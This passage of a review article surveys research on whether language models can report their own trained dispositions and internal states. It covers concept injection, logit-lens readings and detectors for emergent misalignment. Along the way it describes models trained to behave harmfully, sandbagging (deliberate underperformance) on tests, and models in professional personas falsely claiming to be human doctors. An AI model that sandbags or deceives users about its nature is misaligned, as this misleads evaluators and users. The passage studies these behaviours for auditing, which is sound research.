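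One of Bozoukov and colleagues' results fits this explanation. When they applied the vectors for risky choices to questions about code, and the vectors for insecure code to questions about risk, the answers matched the target behaviour only about 10–22% of the time. Each vector seems to carry one topic rather than produce a general ability to describe oneself. It is harder to see how activating one concept could produce the reports in Plunkett and colleagues' experiment, which covered 500 separate random weights.

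#### Choices first, reports later

Atkinson, Plunkett and Bau (2026), in *Identifying Introspection From the Inside*, found that a model can learn a preference well before it can report it accurately. They repeated the random-weights experiment on open Qwen3 models and tested them at several points during training. After 1,000 steps of training only on choices, the 32-billion-parameter model's choices correlated with the intended weights at 0.82, but its reports correlated with its choices at only 0.25. After 3,000 steps of the same training, the figures were 0.92 and 0.83.

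All five Qwen3 models learned to choose well, but when the researchers trained every layer, only the largest came to report its new preferences accurately. Atkinson and colleagues cannot explain why the reports of the models with 4 and 8 billion parameters ended up negatively correlated with their choices. A behavioural test of the smaller models, or of the largest one at step 1,000, would have shown well-learned preferences but almost no self-knowledge of them.

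This makes it unlikely that every example of a choice also teaches the matching report. It does not rule out a stored fact, which may just take longer to form. Atkinson and colleagues note that an accurate model might still be a "correct confabulator", whose reports are right but come from an unrelated mechanism. They found more overlap between the circuits for choosing and reporting in the accurate models, which is evidence that scores on the reports could not provide.

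#### Changing the disposition back

Another way to test the objection is to reverse a disposition and check whether the model's report of it changes too. Vaugrante, Weckauff and Hagendorff did this with three sizes of GPT-4.1 in *Emergently Misaligned Language Models Show Behavioral Self-Awareness That Shifts With Subsequent Realignment* (2026). They used emergent misalignment, an effect in which training a model on a narrow fault makes it harmful much more widely. They trained some models on 800 wrong answers to trivia questions and others on 6,000 examples of insecure code, then trained them again on correct answers or secure code.

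At each stage, the researchers measured how harmful the models' answers were and had the models rate themselves on traits such as harmfulness. On a scale from 0 to 1, the harmfulness of the trivia models' worst answers rose from about 0.07 to 0.71, and fell to 0.43 after the second round of training. Their self-ratings rose from near zero to 0.62 and then fell to 0.14. Across all 15 versions, self-ratings and measured harm had a rank correlation of 0.79.

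The reversal shows that these self-descriptions can change. But the retrained trivia models rated themselves almost harmless while their answers were still fairly harmful. This gap came mainly from the two smaller models, since the largest had nearly returned to normal. If the self-ratings depended directly on whatever produced the harmful answers, they should not have fallen so much further than the harmfulness of the answers did.

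Other features of the experiment could also have raised the self-ratings. A model that has learned to answer trivia questions wrongly might call itself harmful because "harmless" is the answer it would normally give. That explanation doesn't apply to the models trained on insecure code, whose self-ratings averaged 0.36. However, those models often gave irrelevant replies, such as instructions about code, and in two of the four question formats the researchers scored ambiguous replies as 0.5. A model that gave only ambiguous replies would therefore look moderately aware of being harmful. It would help to ask the same models about traits that the training should not have changed.

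### Asking the right question

Even if these reports come from stored facts, a developer cannot conclude that a model lacks self-knowledge just because nothing in its training was meant to provide it. Betley and colleagues' models could describe themselves although nobody had trained them to. A test may also miss such knowledge, because the answer depends heavily on the form of the question. Models that could not name their trigger sometimes recognised that they had one, and Vaugrante and colleagues' trivia models rated themselves as much more harmful when choosing between two words than when giving a number.

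A targeted question such as "risk or safety?" also requires the evaluator to suspect that risk is the issue. General questions, such as whether the model has any unusual habits, avoid this requirement but often fail. In *Introspection Adapters*, Shenoy, Yang and colleagues (2026) gave Qwen3 models a wide range of unusual behaviours and asked them general questions. The models described the behaviour correctly less than 10% of the time, whatever their size.

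The researchers then trained a single adapter on many copies of a model, each with a different known behaviour, to make each copy describe its own behaviour. They attached the adapter to new copies with behaviours it had not been trained on. The rate of correct descriptions rose to 38% for the smallest model and 77% for the largest, which has 14 billion parameters. For the largest model, even a bias vector at one layer more than doubled the rate. Shenoy and colleagues conclude that the models already had most of the information and needed only a small change to express it.

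A better way of asking can also produce more false reports. With the adapter attached, models often claimed behaviours that they lacked but that had featured in the adapter's training. In one test, Shenoy and colleagues looked for sandbagging, or deliberate underperformance. Two models that sandbagged reported something like it in 33% of their answers, but models that did not sandbag also reported it in 16% of theirs. An evaluator who questioned only the two sandbagging models could not have told how much of the 33% was self-knowledge.

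Deliberately trained dispositions are also easier to test than the changes that developers most need to find. A company might fine-tune a model on ordinary customer-service conversations and weaken its refusals without noticing. *Introspecting Alignment Shifts Beyond Behaviors Implanted Through Fine-Tuning* (Yoshida, Gomezjurado Gonzalez and colleagues, 2026) studied such side effects in 213 fine-tuned models from a public website. Because nobody had chosen the changes, the researchers first had to run each model and its original version on 1,523 safety-related prompts to establish what a correct report would be. They then trained adapters to report whether a model had become safer or riskier. The adapters generalised to models and kinds of harm that were not in their training data.

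## Testing reports of internal states by changing those states

A disposition such as risk-seeking shows in a model's choices, so experimenters can check reports of it against behaviour. A passing internal state may not show in behaviour at all. Comșa and Shanahan (2025), in *Does It Make Sense to Speak of Introspection in Large Language Models?*, asked Google's Gemini 1.5 Pro to write a short poem about elephants and describe its creative process. The model listed six steps and claimed to have read the poem aloud several times, which it had no means of doing. It also wrote that it had started by thinking about the key characteristics of elephants. That might loosely describe something in its activations, or the model might be repeating how people talk about writing poems. Asking it more questions would not show which is true, because the same process would produce those answers too.

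Experimenters can better test a system's reports of its internal states by setting those states themselves. They then know what a true report would be, and can check whether the report changes when they change the state.

### Reporting the sampling temperature

The simplest state to set is the sampling temperature. The network gives every token $i$ a score $z_i$, and the software turns the scores into probabilities using the temperature $T$:

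$$P(i) = \frac{e^{z_i/T}}{\sum_j e^{z_j/T}}$$

Raising the temperature shifts probability from the most likely tokens to less likely ones. The user chooses the temperature for each conversation, so a model cannot have learned its value in training.

Comșa and Shanahan tested Gemini 1.0 Pro at temperatures of 0.5 and 1.5. When they asked for the temperature directly, the model usually denied having one. They then had it write a short sentence about elephants and judge from that sentence whether its temperature was high or low, which it could do correctly. They count this as a minimal case of introspection, because the temperature affected the sentence and the sentence affected the report.

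Song and colleagues object that this is like taking a sleeping person's temperature and showing them the thermometer when they wake up. The person can then say correctly whether they have a fever, but so can anyone else who sees the thermometer.

To test the objection, Song and colleagues had four GPT and Gemini models write a "factual" sentence, a "crazy" sentence or just a sentence, at temperatures from 0 to 2. The models nearly always reported a high temperature after a crazy sentence and a low one after a factual sentence, so they were judging the style of the text rather than the temperature. In a second experiment, the models judged temperature no better than chance, and were no more accurate on their own sentences than on those of other models. These reports therefore fail Song and colleagues' criterion for introspection, because a third party could do as well with no more computation.

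Temperature is unusually hard for a model to report, though, because the software applies it after the network's last layer. The setting can affect the model's later computation only through the tokens already picked, which anyone can read. A model could therefore have excellent access to its activations and still fail this test.

### Labels taken from the activations

In 2025, Li Ji-An and colleagues tested whether models can monitor their own activations. They borrowed from neurofeedback, in which people watch a live readout of their physiological signals and learn to control them. The researchers recorded a Llama model's activations while it read sentences such as "I told my baby I loved her when she cried", and measured how far the activations pointed in a chosen direction. They gave each sentence one of two labels, depending on whether this value was high or low. They then showed the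 model a list of labelled sentences and asked it to predict the labels of new ones. It did better than chance, which the researchers took as evidence that it could monitor its own activations.

But the activations depend on the sentence. If the chosen direction separates ethical acts from unethical ones, a model can work out the labels just by reading. Singh and colleagues checked this in two ways:

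- In the original experiment, one direction came from a classifier trained to recognise unethical acts. Singh and colleagues shuffled the ethical labels before training the classifier. This produced an arbitrary direction, which still gave every sentence a definite value but no longer matched its meaning. The model's accuracy fell almost to what it would have scored by always giving the more common label.
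- Another direction was the one along which the activations varied most. Here, Singh and colleagues trained a simple classifier on the input vectors, before any layer had processed them. It predicted the labels at least as well as the model did.

They found the same problem in a 2026 study by Noam Steinmetz Yalon and colleagues, in which a prompt contradicts something the model has learned, for example by saying that the capital of France is Rome. The models had to predict which of three groups their activations fell into, with the groups defined by how strongly the activations encoded one of the competing answers. The models were right 39–47% of the time on balanced test data, where chance is 33%. Classifiers that had seen only two names, such as "France" and "Rome", were right 48–54% of the time.

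The result with shuffled labels is weaker evidence than the classifiers' success. A person who can report their mood might not be able to report the activity of a random set of their neurons, so a model that fails on an arbitrary direction might still be able to monitor other internal states. The classifiers' success shows that a model can pass these tests without privileged access.

### Injecting a concept

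To remove such clues, the experimenter needs to change the internal state without changing the text. Jack Lindsey of Anthropic did this in *Emergent Introspective Awareness in Large Language Models* with a method called concept injection. He added the activation pattern of a known concept to a running model and asked the model whether it noticed anything.

To find the pattern for "bread", he gave the model the prompt "Tell me about bread" and recorded the activations at one layer just before the reply. He then subtracted the average activations for other words, which left a vector for what was distinctive about bread:

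$$v_{\text{bread}} = a_{\text{bread}} - \bar{a}_{\text{other words}}$$

During the test, he added this vector to the model's activations $h$ at the same layer, multiplied by a strength $\alpha$:

$$h' = h + \alpha\, v_{\text{bread}}$$

The test prompt explains that a researcher can inject "thoughts" into the model's mind and that some trials are controls. It then asks whether the model detects an injected thought and, if so, what it is about. The injection starts just before this question and continues while the model replies. The prompt is the same on every trial, so it doesn't reveal whether a thought is being injected.

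Lindsey used 50 randomly chosen words and had another model, Claude Sonnet 4, grade the replies. A reply counted as a success only if it:

- claimed to detect an injected thought;
- named the right concept;
- claimed the detection before mentioning the concept;
- was coherent.

It matters whether a model reports the injection before or after it mentions the concept, because an injection tends to make a model talk about the concept anyway, and the model could then infer from its own words that something had happened. In one case, Lindsey injected "amphitheaters" at a late layer. The model first denied detecting anything, then described its state as feeling like "my typical amphitheaters", and only then reported an injected thought.

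Claude Opus 4 and 4.1 did best of the nine released models that Lindsey tested. They succeeded on about 20% of trials at the best combination of layer and strength. None of the released models reported an injection in 100 control trials, so their underlying false positive rate is unlikely to be above about 3%. Some versions with different post-training to minimise refusals often reported injections that had not happened. Base models did too, and none of them had more successes than false positives.

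The injection worked best about two thirds of the way through the network and at a moderate strength. The model usually reported nothing if the injection was too weak, and the concept dominated its reply if the injection was too strong. For example, a model injected with "vegetables" wrote that "fruits and vegetables are good for me". At intermediate strengths, the model sometimes denied the injection while clearly showing its effects. After an injection of "ocean", it once denied having any injected thought and added that the ocean remained calm.

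The prompt also needed to tell the model what to look for. When Lindsey asked only "Are you experiencing anything unusual?", the injection raised the share of positive answers from 20% to 42%, but just two of the 50 replies suggested that the model had recognised the concept. Even a successful reply may include invented details. For example, Opus 4.1 called one injected thought "overly intense", and the experiment gives no way to check that description.

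Lindsey sets four conditions for what he calls introspective awareness. The report must be accurate, it must depend causally on the state it describes, and the model must not have inferred it from its own output. Fourth, the report must come from an internal representation of the state, such as "a thought about bread", and not just from a tendency to say "bread". This last condition is close to what Singh and colleagues call second-order computation. Lindsey acknowledges that he has not shown that models meet it, but argues that the design provides indirect evidence, because a tendency to say "bread" would not by itself make a model answer "yes" when asked whether it detects an injected thought.

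### Disowned words and silent concepts

In a second experiment, Lindsey asked models which word came to mind when they read a sentence, but wrote the reply himself, using a random word such as "bread". He then asked whether they had meant to say it. The models usually replied that it was an accident, which was correct in the sense that they had not chosen the word. But if he injected the "bread" vector while a model was reading the original sentence, the model more often accepted the word as intentional and invented a reason for it.

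Injecting a different word did not have the same effect, and neither did injecting "bread" after the forced reply. The model therefore seems to compare the reply with earlier activations, which may include a prediction of what it was about to say. Its report is false but depends on an internal state, and a test that scored only accuracy would miss that dependence. The effect was strongest when the injection was slightly over halfway through the network. Injecting at the layer that had worked best for detecting injected thoughts was not effective here, so Lindsey concludes that the two abilities probably use different mechanisms.

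He also tested whether models can control their activations on request. He asked a model to copy a sentence while either thinking or not thinking about aquariums. Its activations resembled the "aquariums" vector more in the first case, but usually showed some trace of it in the second. Offering a reward for thinking about aquariums had much the same effect as an instruction. In the newer models, the trace disappeared by the last layer and so had little influence on the words they wrote.

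All the models showed some of this control, but it is weak evidence of self-knowledge because they did not have to report anything. Reading the word "aquariums" in the prompt would leave some trace in a model's activations, and an instruction to think about aquariums could strengthen that trace in the same way as an instruction to write about them. Singh and colleagues make a similar point about the neurofeedback experiments, where models also had to control their activations. A model that can choose what to write about will change its activations in the process.

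### A shift towards "yes"

Injection might make a model more likely to answer "yes" to any question. Hahami, Sinha and colleagues (2026), in *Detecting the Disturbance*, found this in Llama 3.1 8B, a small open model. They measured how much an injection raised the model's score for "YES" relative to "NO". A strong injection at the first layer raised this relative score by 3.19 when they asked about an injected thought, and by 3.22 when they asked factual questions such as whether humans can breathe underwater without equipment. Across 40 combinations of layer and strength, the shifts for the two kinds of question had a correlation of 0.999.

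If every shift towards "YES" counts as a detection, the model's accuracy at this setting was 97%. But it had started with a preference of 3.96 for "NO", so on average it still favoured "NO" after the injection and would seldom have reported an injection in its answers.

This does not explain Lindsey's results, because in a similar control, injecting the same vectors into Opus 4.1 did not make it answer "yes" more often to unrelated questions. Lederman and Mahowald (2026), in *Emergent Introspection in AI is Content-Agnostic*, also found little general bias in two large open models, Qwen3-235B and Llama 3.1 405B. Even under injection, the models rarely claimed, for example, that penguins live at the North Pole.

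However, the bias was larger when an absurd question had the same format as the real one. Lederman and Mahowald told Qwen that on half the trials the researcher would give it the feeling of having hands, then asked whether it had that feeling. At one of the best settings for detecting injections, it said "yes" 29% of the time. It also agreed 16% of the time that Donald Trump was injecting thoughts into a cow's mind, but never without an injection. At the settings Lederman and Mahowald considered most reliable, these rates stayed below those for the real question, so the format explains some but not all of the reports of injected thoughts.

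Lederman and Mahowald also injected a concept into the model and asked it whether *another* model had received an injected thought. At many layers, it answered "yes" about as often as when asked about itself. At some early layers it did so much less often, which they at first took as a sign that the model had direct access to its own state. But the question about another model came in a much longer prompt, and when they asked the model about itself in a similarly long prompt, its rate of "yes" answers at those layers fell too. With a short prompt for both questions, the rate was still often higher when the model was asked about itself, but they are now less confident of their original interpretation.

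A better way to avoid the bias towards answering "yes" is to ask a question that isn't yes-or-no. Hahami and colleagues showed Llama ten sentences, injected a concept into one of them, and asked which one. The model answered correctly up to 88% of the time, compared with 10% by chance. When they injected a concept into two sentences at different strengths, it picked the stronger injection up to 83% of the time (50% by chance). They moved the injection between the sentences, so a preference for a certain position or sentence cannot explain the results.

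The model might have named whichever sentence stood out. Hahami and colleagues ended the prompt with the beginning of a reply that already said the model had detected an injection, so the model only had to supply a number. A control could ask it to pick any sentence, or the most surprising one. If it still picked the altered sentence, the test would show that the injection made the sentence stand out, but not that the model had recognised an injection.

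These successes also came only from injections in roughly the first third of the network. An injection at the first layer changes the vectors that represent the words, so its effect may be similar to changing the text. Lindsey's method worked best much later in the network, where the activations are further removed from the individual words.

### Noticing something without knowing what

To pass Lindsey's test, a model must both detect the injection and name the concept. Naming the concept is less impressive because the injection makes related words more likely, so a model that has claimed to detect a thought may name the right concept for that reason alone. Lindsey accepts this and regards the detection as the result that needs explaining.

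Lederman and Mahowald used 821 concepts to test whether models have any further access to the content. At the best layer, Qwen reported an injection in 54% of replies and Llama in 32%, but neither model named the right concept more than 14% of the time at any layer. These figures count only coherent replies, and the researchers accepted settings at which as few as 5% of replies were coherent. Neither model reported an injection on control trials, but there were only 30 of these for Qwen and 50 for Llama.

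Of Qwen's 4,733 wrong guesses, 75% were "apple", which was also Llama's most common wrong guess, at 21%. A model with partial access to an injected concept might instead guess a related word, such as "sea" or "wave" for "ocean". Even without "apple", Qwen's wrong guesses tended to be more concrete and more pleasant than the injected concepts. Similarly, Lindsey found that a version of Opus 4 that often reported injections on control trials named "apple" and "elephant" most often.

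Three further experiments separated detection from naming:

- Lederman and Mahowald put the concept word into the conversation before the test, as an unexplained reply by the model. This improved naming by up to 18 percentage points in Qwen and detection by up to 11. On control trials, the models still never reported an injection.
- They stopped the injection at the end of the prompt, before Qwen began to reply. It detected injections almost as often as before, but with injections in the later layers it mentioned the concept much less often.
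- They recorded when Qwen named a concept. Wrong guesses came about 12 words into the reply. Correct ones came later, on average after about 43 words for injections at layer 35.

These results suggest that the model first detects something unusual, then either guesses a typical word or gradually drifts towards the injected concept. Lederman and Mahowald compare this to Nisbett and Wilson's account of how people may notice a change in themselves and then invent an explanation for it.

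Other researchers report that models have more access to the content. In *Latent Introspection*, Pearson-Vogel, Vanek and colleagues (2026) found that a 32-billion-parameter Qwen model could identify which concept they had injected earlier in the conversation, although by default its written answers denied any injection. Lederman and Mahowald reply that an earlier injection can leave traces that make the concept more likely without the model having recognised it. To test this, researchers could compare the question about injected thoughts with a neutral request to pick a word from the same list. If the model is equally likely to choose the injected concept in both cases, the traces alone could explain its correct answers.

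### An injection or any other oddity

A model may detect that it is in an unusual state without detecting that anyone has altered its activations. We cannot tell from the scores in Lindsey's experiment which of these the model's reports track, because injection trials involve both an unusual state and altered activations, and control trials involve neither.

To test whether a model can detect interference with its activations specifically, Singh and colleagues added a "gaslight" condition, in which they manipulated the prompt and left the activations alone. The prompt told the model, for instance, that it was obsessed with a certain concept and that everything it wanted to say related to it. A model that can detect such interference should not report an injection in this condition.

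When the only choices were an injection or nothing, Gemma-3-27B reported an injection on 11% of injection trials and none of the control trials, which resembles Lindsey's result. But it also reported an injection on 49% of the trials with a manipulated prompt. The prompt had pushed the model towards a concept and the model had no option to report this, which makes the answer less of a mistake than it seems.

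Singh and colleagues therefore added a third option, a manipulated prompt. The table shows the answers of Llama-3.1-70B with one version of the question.

| What the researchers did | "Nothing" | "Injection" | "Manipulated prompt" |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 66% | 12% | 22% |
| Injected a concept | 22% | 40% | 38% |
| Manipulated the prompt | 55% | 17% | 28% |

The model reported an injection more than twice as often when there had been one as when the prompt had been manipulated, so its answers contain some information about the source of the interference. But it was more likely to report prompt manipulation after an injection than after an actual prompt manipulation. The injection mainly made it more likely to report interference of some kind. With the other version of the question, it did little better than chance. No model that passed the test with two options could reliably distinguish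 the two kinds of interference when given three options.

These results may not apply to Claude, which Singh and colleagues could not test because only Anthropic has access to its activations. They injected at the layer where each model detected injections most accurately, which for Llama-3.1-70B was layer 2 of 80. An injection that early may be hard to distinguish from a change in the text because it resembles one. A fairer comparison would also use injections two thirds of the way through the network.

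Knowing where a state came from is different from knowing that one is in it. A person may notice that a tune is stuck in their head without knowing whether they heard it on the radio or remembered it. Singh and colleagues accept this distinction, so they do not conclude that the models lack introspection. They also point out that a model could pass the three-option test without second-order computation, for example by responding to a pattern that only injections produce.

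Even a general sensitivity to anything unusual goes beyond what the temperature and neurofeedback tests required. If the prompt is the same on every trial, a model that reports injections more often when they occur must be responding to its activations. A third party who saw only the prompt could not do as well, so the test meets the condition of privileged access. But a third party who could read the activations might easily detect the injection by checking whether they were unusual for that prompt. Whether the model meets Song and colleagues' stricter criterion therefore depends on what the third party is allowed to measure.

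Two newer designs are meant to identify what the model is responding to. *Open-Weight Masked Introspection* (2026) compares injections with other disturbances that have a similar effect on the model. *Did I See It or Think It?* (2026) injects concepts into models that process both images and text. A reply counts as a success only if the model reports having thought of the concept and does not claim to have seen it in the image.

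### Mixed replications and trained detectors

Attempts to repeat Lindsey's experiment on other models have had conflicting results. Lederman and Mahowald found the effect in Llama 3.1 405B, but *Emergent introspection does not replicate on Llama 3.1 405B* reports no effect in the same model. It suggests that Anthropic's post-training may account for Lindsey's result. That cannot be the whole explanation if Lederman and Mahowald are right that the effect occurs in Llama and Qwen. The strength of the injection may matter too. Lederman and Mahowald found much lower detection rates in Llama with weaker injections, which they left out of their main results.

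Models detect injections much more reliably when they are trained for the task. Joshua Fonseca Rivera and David Africa fine-tuned a 32-billion-parameter Qwen model, which then detected 95.5% of injections with no false positives. This shows that the network contains the information needed to detect an injection, and that an ordinary model may fail only because it has not learned to report it.

A model can score highly after training without becoming better at reporting its states in general. In *LLM introspection training does not transfer to metacognitive modeling*, Thompson, Graziano and Ackerman trained a small open model to detect injections with 100% accuracy and to name the injected concept with 84% accuracy. A model trained only to detect injections improved little at naming the concepts. Neither kind of training did much to help the model deliberately control how strongly it represented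 a concept.

This limits what researchers can learn from the test about ordinary self-reports. Models don't encounter injected vectors in normal use, and the injected concepts are deliberately unrelated to the context. When a user asks a model why it refused a request or how sure it is, the relevant state usually fits the context, so a mechanism that detects unusual activations would have nothing to detect. To test such reports, researchers would have to alter the states that normally produce refusals or doubt, keeping them within their usual range, and check whether the model's explanations change to match.

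## Self-knowledge that a model has but does not state

Latent self-knowledge is self-knowledge that researchers can detect inside a model but that the model leaves out of its ordinary answers. For example, a model may register an injected concept but still answer "no", the same reply it would give if it had registered nothing. The strongest evidence for this comes from Pearson-Vogel and colleagues, who found that a Qwen model denied injections even though its later layers responded to them.

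### An injection that ends before the question

In Lindsey's original experiment, the injection continued while the model replied, so it could affect the reply directly. Pearson-Vogel and colleagues avoided this by using the way transformers store earlier text. For each token, every attention step computes two vectors, a key and a value. When the model processes later tokens, it uses the keys to find relevant earlier tokens and takes information from their values. Software usually keeps these vectors in a KV cache to avoid recomputing them.

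Each trial had four steps:

1. The researchers added a concept's vector to layers 21–42 of the model's 64 layers while it processed a first message and a fixed reply.
2. They removed the vector but kept the stored keys and values.
3. They added a second message, which asked whether the model detected an injected thought, and began the model's answer with "The answer is".
4. They recorded the probability that the next word would be "yes".

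The text was the same with and without an injection, the model wrote nothing during the injection, and the researchers injected nothing while it answered. Any difference in the answer therefore had to come from the stored keys and values. The researchers used nine concepts, including cats, bread, truth and death, and built the vector for each concept ten times with different random seeds.

When asked a plain question, the model gave "yes" an average probability of 0.2% without an injection and 0.3% with one. Sampled answers would almost always have been "no" in both cases.

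### Reading the layers before the answer

After the last layer, a language model rescales its final vector and multiplies it by a matrix that gives every token in the vocabulary a score. The logit lens, which nostalgebraist introduced in *interpreting GPT* (2020), applies this last step to the vectors from earlier layers:

$$\text{scores}_\ell = W_U \cdot \text{LayerNorm}(h_\ell)$$

Here $h_\ell$ is the vector at layer $\ell$, LayerNorm is the model's final rescaling step, and $W_U$ is the matrix that turns a vector into scores. The result is the word the model would score highest if it stopped at layer $\ell$.

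Using this method, Pearson-Vogel and colleagues found that an injection began to raise the probability of "yes" at around layer 48. The difference between trials with and without an injection was largest at layers 58–62, where the probability of "yes" came close to 100% under the most helpful prompts. The difference then shrank sharply in the last two or three layers, and Llama-3.3-70B and Qwen2.5-72B showed a similar drop.

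Lederman and Mahowald saw the same pattern in their two larger models, even in trials where the model had denied an injection. In the middle layers, the ratio of "yes" to "no" was often 10 to 1,000 times as high as without an injection, but it fell in the late layers. Injections lowered the ratio on factual questions whose answer was "no", so a general shift towards "yes" cannot explain the result.

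Macar, Yang and colleagues (2026), in *Mechanisms of Introspective Awareness*, offer a possible mechanism, which they traced in Gemma-3-27B. Some late-layer features promote "No" as the default answer, and an injected concept activates features in earlier layers that suppress these late-layer features. If the suppression is weak, "No" remains the more likely answer. Pearson-Vogel and colleagues have not tested whether this happens in their Qwen model.

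The logit lens can mislead because it decodes vectors that later layers will still change. In one example from *Eliciting Latent Predictions from Transformers with the Tuned Lens* (2023), it produced nothing interpretable before layer 21 of a small GPT-Neo model. The lack of a signal before layer 48 may therefore be a failure of the method. Similarly, a high probability of "yes" at layer 60 does not mean that the model settled on that answer and then changed it. It is safer to compare trials with and without an injection at the same layer, as both teams did.

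### One question in 24 versions

Pearson-Vogel and colleagues asked their question in four ways. One version accurately described an injection into the model's activations, while another falsely said that they had fine-tuned its weights. A vague version asked whether some concept seemed particularly salient, and a poetic one asked whether anything was "echoing". They combined each with six kinds of background text:

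- none;
- a document arguing that models can introspect, which explained the KV cache and included the abstract of Lindsey's paper;
- meaningless Latin filler of the same length;
- a poetic text about salience;
- a cheerful text about gardening;
- a history of introspection in human psychology.

The table gives four of the results for the accurate description. The figures for the filler and the poetic text come from the researchers' blog post, *Latent Introspection (and other open-source introspection papers)*.

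| Background text | "Yes" without an injection | "Yes" with an injection |
|---|---|---|
| None | 0.2% | 0.3% |
| Latin filler | 0.8% | 4.8% |
| Document on introspection | 0.8% | 39.9% |
| Poetic text about salience | 46.9% | 30.2% |

The document on introspection raised the false positive rate by only 0.6 percentage points, so it did not simply make the model more likely to say "yes". The poetic text did, and with that text an injection made "yes" less likely.

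The researchers compared all 24 prompts by averaging each one's accuracy on trials with an injection and its accuracy on trials without one. A model that always gives the same answer scores 50%. The plain question scored 50.1%, and the best prompt, the vague question with Latin filler, scored 84%. With the document on introspection, the false story about fine-tuning also scored 84%, while the accurate description scored 70%, so the model was evidently not identifying what the researchers had done to it.

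The vague question may also be easier for a reason that has little to do with self-knowledge. If the concept of death is unusually active in a model, it can truthfully say that some concept seems salient without detecting any interference. Pearson-Vogel and colleagues accept this.

A prompt that reveals an ability in one model can hide it in another. With the accurate description, the document instead lowered Llama-3.3-70B's accuracy from 75.2% to 37.9%. Its false positive rate rose to 97%, and given its accuracy, it must have said "yes" on about 73% of the trials with an injection. An evaluator who ran only those trials would have mistaken that 73% for success. The same document raised Qwen2.5-72B's accuracy from 55% to 88.6%, but most other documents helped it too.

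### Checking for a general disturbance

An injection might change the answer to any question, so the researchers also asked questions unrelated to introspection. With the accurate description, an injection shifted "yes" answers by less than 0.2 percentage points on questions with a clear answer, such as whether the Earth is a planet. The shift was up to 8.0 points on matters of opinion or definition, such as whether pineapple belongs on pizza, and up to 25.8 points on questions that people often get wrong, such as whether snakes have eyelids.

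The largest shift on the question about injections was 39.1 points, but answers to the questions about common misconceptions shifted more under several prompts. Injections seem to affect a model's uncertain answers, and its answer about its own activations may be one of them. However, random vectors of the same size raised "yes" by an average of only 0.24 points, compared with 21.1 points for the concept vectors under the same prompts.

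These controls also show that the change from 0.2% to 0.3% establishes little by itself, because the researchers treat shifts of that size on unrelated questions as negligible.

Whether the model can tell which concept they injected is a better test. The researchers gave it a numbered list of the nine concepts, shuffled each time, with "no injection" as a tenth option, and asked for a number. They used the logit lens to read the probability of each digit at layer 62. They then calculated the mutual information between the injected concept $i$ and the predicted concept $j$, leaving out the "no injection" option:

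$$I = \sum_{i,j} P(i,j)\,\log_2 \frac{P(i,j)}{P(i)\,P(j)}$$

Mutual information is zero if the predictions are unrelated to the injections, and $\log_2 9 \approx 3.17$ bits if every prediction is correct. The best of the 24 prompts reached 1.66 bits, which is about as informative as narrowing nine equally likely concepts down to three. With that prompt, the model identified "programming" 99.9% of the time and "truth" 86% of the time, but never "cats" or "bread".

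With the accurate description and no document, the figure was still 0.61 bits, although the yes-or-no answer to the same description revealed almost nothing. This is the clearest sign that the model contained information that the yes-or-no question did not detect. The figure dropped in the last two layers, so much of that information did not reach the output either.

### How many answers a test would need

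An evaluator who sees only sampled answers could in principle detect a small shift by collecting enough of them. Suppose the true rates of "yes" are $p_1$ without an injection and $p_2$ with one. A standard approximation for the number of answers needed in each condition is

$$n = \frac{(z_{\alpha/2} + z_{\beta})^2\,\left[p_1(1-p_1) + p_2(1-p_2)\right]}{(p_1 - p_2)^2}$$

For a 5% significance level and an 80% chance of detecting a real difference, $z_{\alpha/2} = 1.96$ and $z_\beta = 0.84$, so the first factor is about 7.85. For the plain question,

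$$n \approx \frac{7.85 \times (0.001996 + 0.002991)}{0.001^2} \approx 39{,}000$$

With the document on introspection,

$$n \approx \frac{7.85 \times (0.0079 + 0.2398)}{0.391^2} \approx 13$$

Both numbers are rough. An exact test would need a few more than 13 answers, and the first result is very sensitive to rounding in the published percentages. True rates of 0.16% and 0.34% would require about 12,000 answers, but rates of 0.24% and 0.26% would require almost a million.

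Most tests ask far fewer questions than that. An evaluator who injected a concept 100 times and asked the plain question each time would have a 74% chance of never seeing a "yes". A single "yes" to the plain question would raise the probability of an injection from 50% to only 60%, compared with 98% under the prompt with the document. A single "no" is weak evidence under either prompt. Even with the document, it would lower the probability from 50% to only 38%.

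vgel and colleagues therefore recommend reading the model's output probabilities, which give the rate of "yes" from a single run. This doesn't require access to the internal layers, so an outside evaluator can do it if the developer publishes the probabilities. It works less well for a model that reasons before it answers, because the final probability then depends on the reasoning that the model happened to write.

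The other remedy is to try many wordings, but the best of 24 scores will be partly luck. The evaluator therefore has to retest the winning prompt, with and without injections, on concepts that were not used to choose it. The Llama results also mean that the evaluator has to repeat this search for each model.

Asking a model how confident it is may reveal self-knowledge that a yes-or-no question misses. *Open-Weight Masked Introspection* found that eight open models did no better than chance when asked whether something had altered their computation. One of these models, Qwen2.5-7B, gave the same answer on every trial that could be scored, but it tended to state lower confidence when its computation had been altered. Given a random pair of altered and unaltered trials, choosing the one with lower confidence would identify the altered trial 64.7% of the time, compared with 50% by chance.

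Ratings have problems too. *Don't Ask* (2026) reports that asking a model to rate an emotional state disturbs that state. The rating is also often more closely related to the internal measure of a different state than to the measure of the state being rated.

### When the model has a role to play

Context can also keep a model from stating self-knowledge that nobody doubts it has. Diep (2025), in *AI Identity Disclosure Under Professional Personas*, asked 16 open models four questions about their expertise, such as how they had acquired their knowledge. The models acknowledged being AI in 99.8–99.9% of answers when they had no system prompt or one describing an AI assistant, but in an average of only 36.2% when the system prompt gave them a human profession. Some models falsely claimed to have attended medical school and trained as surgical residents.

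How often models disclosed that they were an AI depended heavily on the role and on how many questions Diep asked. On the first question, models playing a financial adviser disclosed it 35.4% of the time, compared with 3.8% for those playing a neurosurgeon. Over all four questions, the rates were 60.1% and 24.0%. The average rate for individual models ranged from 2.8% to 74.2%, and model size predicted it poorly.

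A separate experiment changed the neurosurgeon prompt:

| Change to the prompt | Answers that disclosed the AI |
|---|---|
| None | 22.7% |
| Told the model that it was roleplaying | 12.4% |
| Told it always to prioritise honesty | 26.2% |
| Told it to answer honestly if asked about its true nature | 66.6% |

The last instruction kept the neurosurgeon role in place, so the role itself did not prevent the models from saying what they were. The instruction's effect varied widely between models, from a fall of 8.0 percentage points to a rise of 89.5.

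Not all of these silences should count as failures of self-modelling. The models were told that they were human professionals and were never asked directly whether they were AIs, so a model that stayed in character was following its instructions. But a deployed model usually has a system prompt, often with a persona. A test of what the model knows about its identity can therefore give very different results with and without that prompt, and neither result reliably predicts the other.

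### Whether a hidden signal is knowledge

Diep's models stated in one context what they left out in another, so there is little doubt that they had the information in a usable form. This is less clear when only a researcher's instruments can find the signal because, as Singh and colleagues argue, a signal can vary with a state without representing it.

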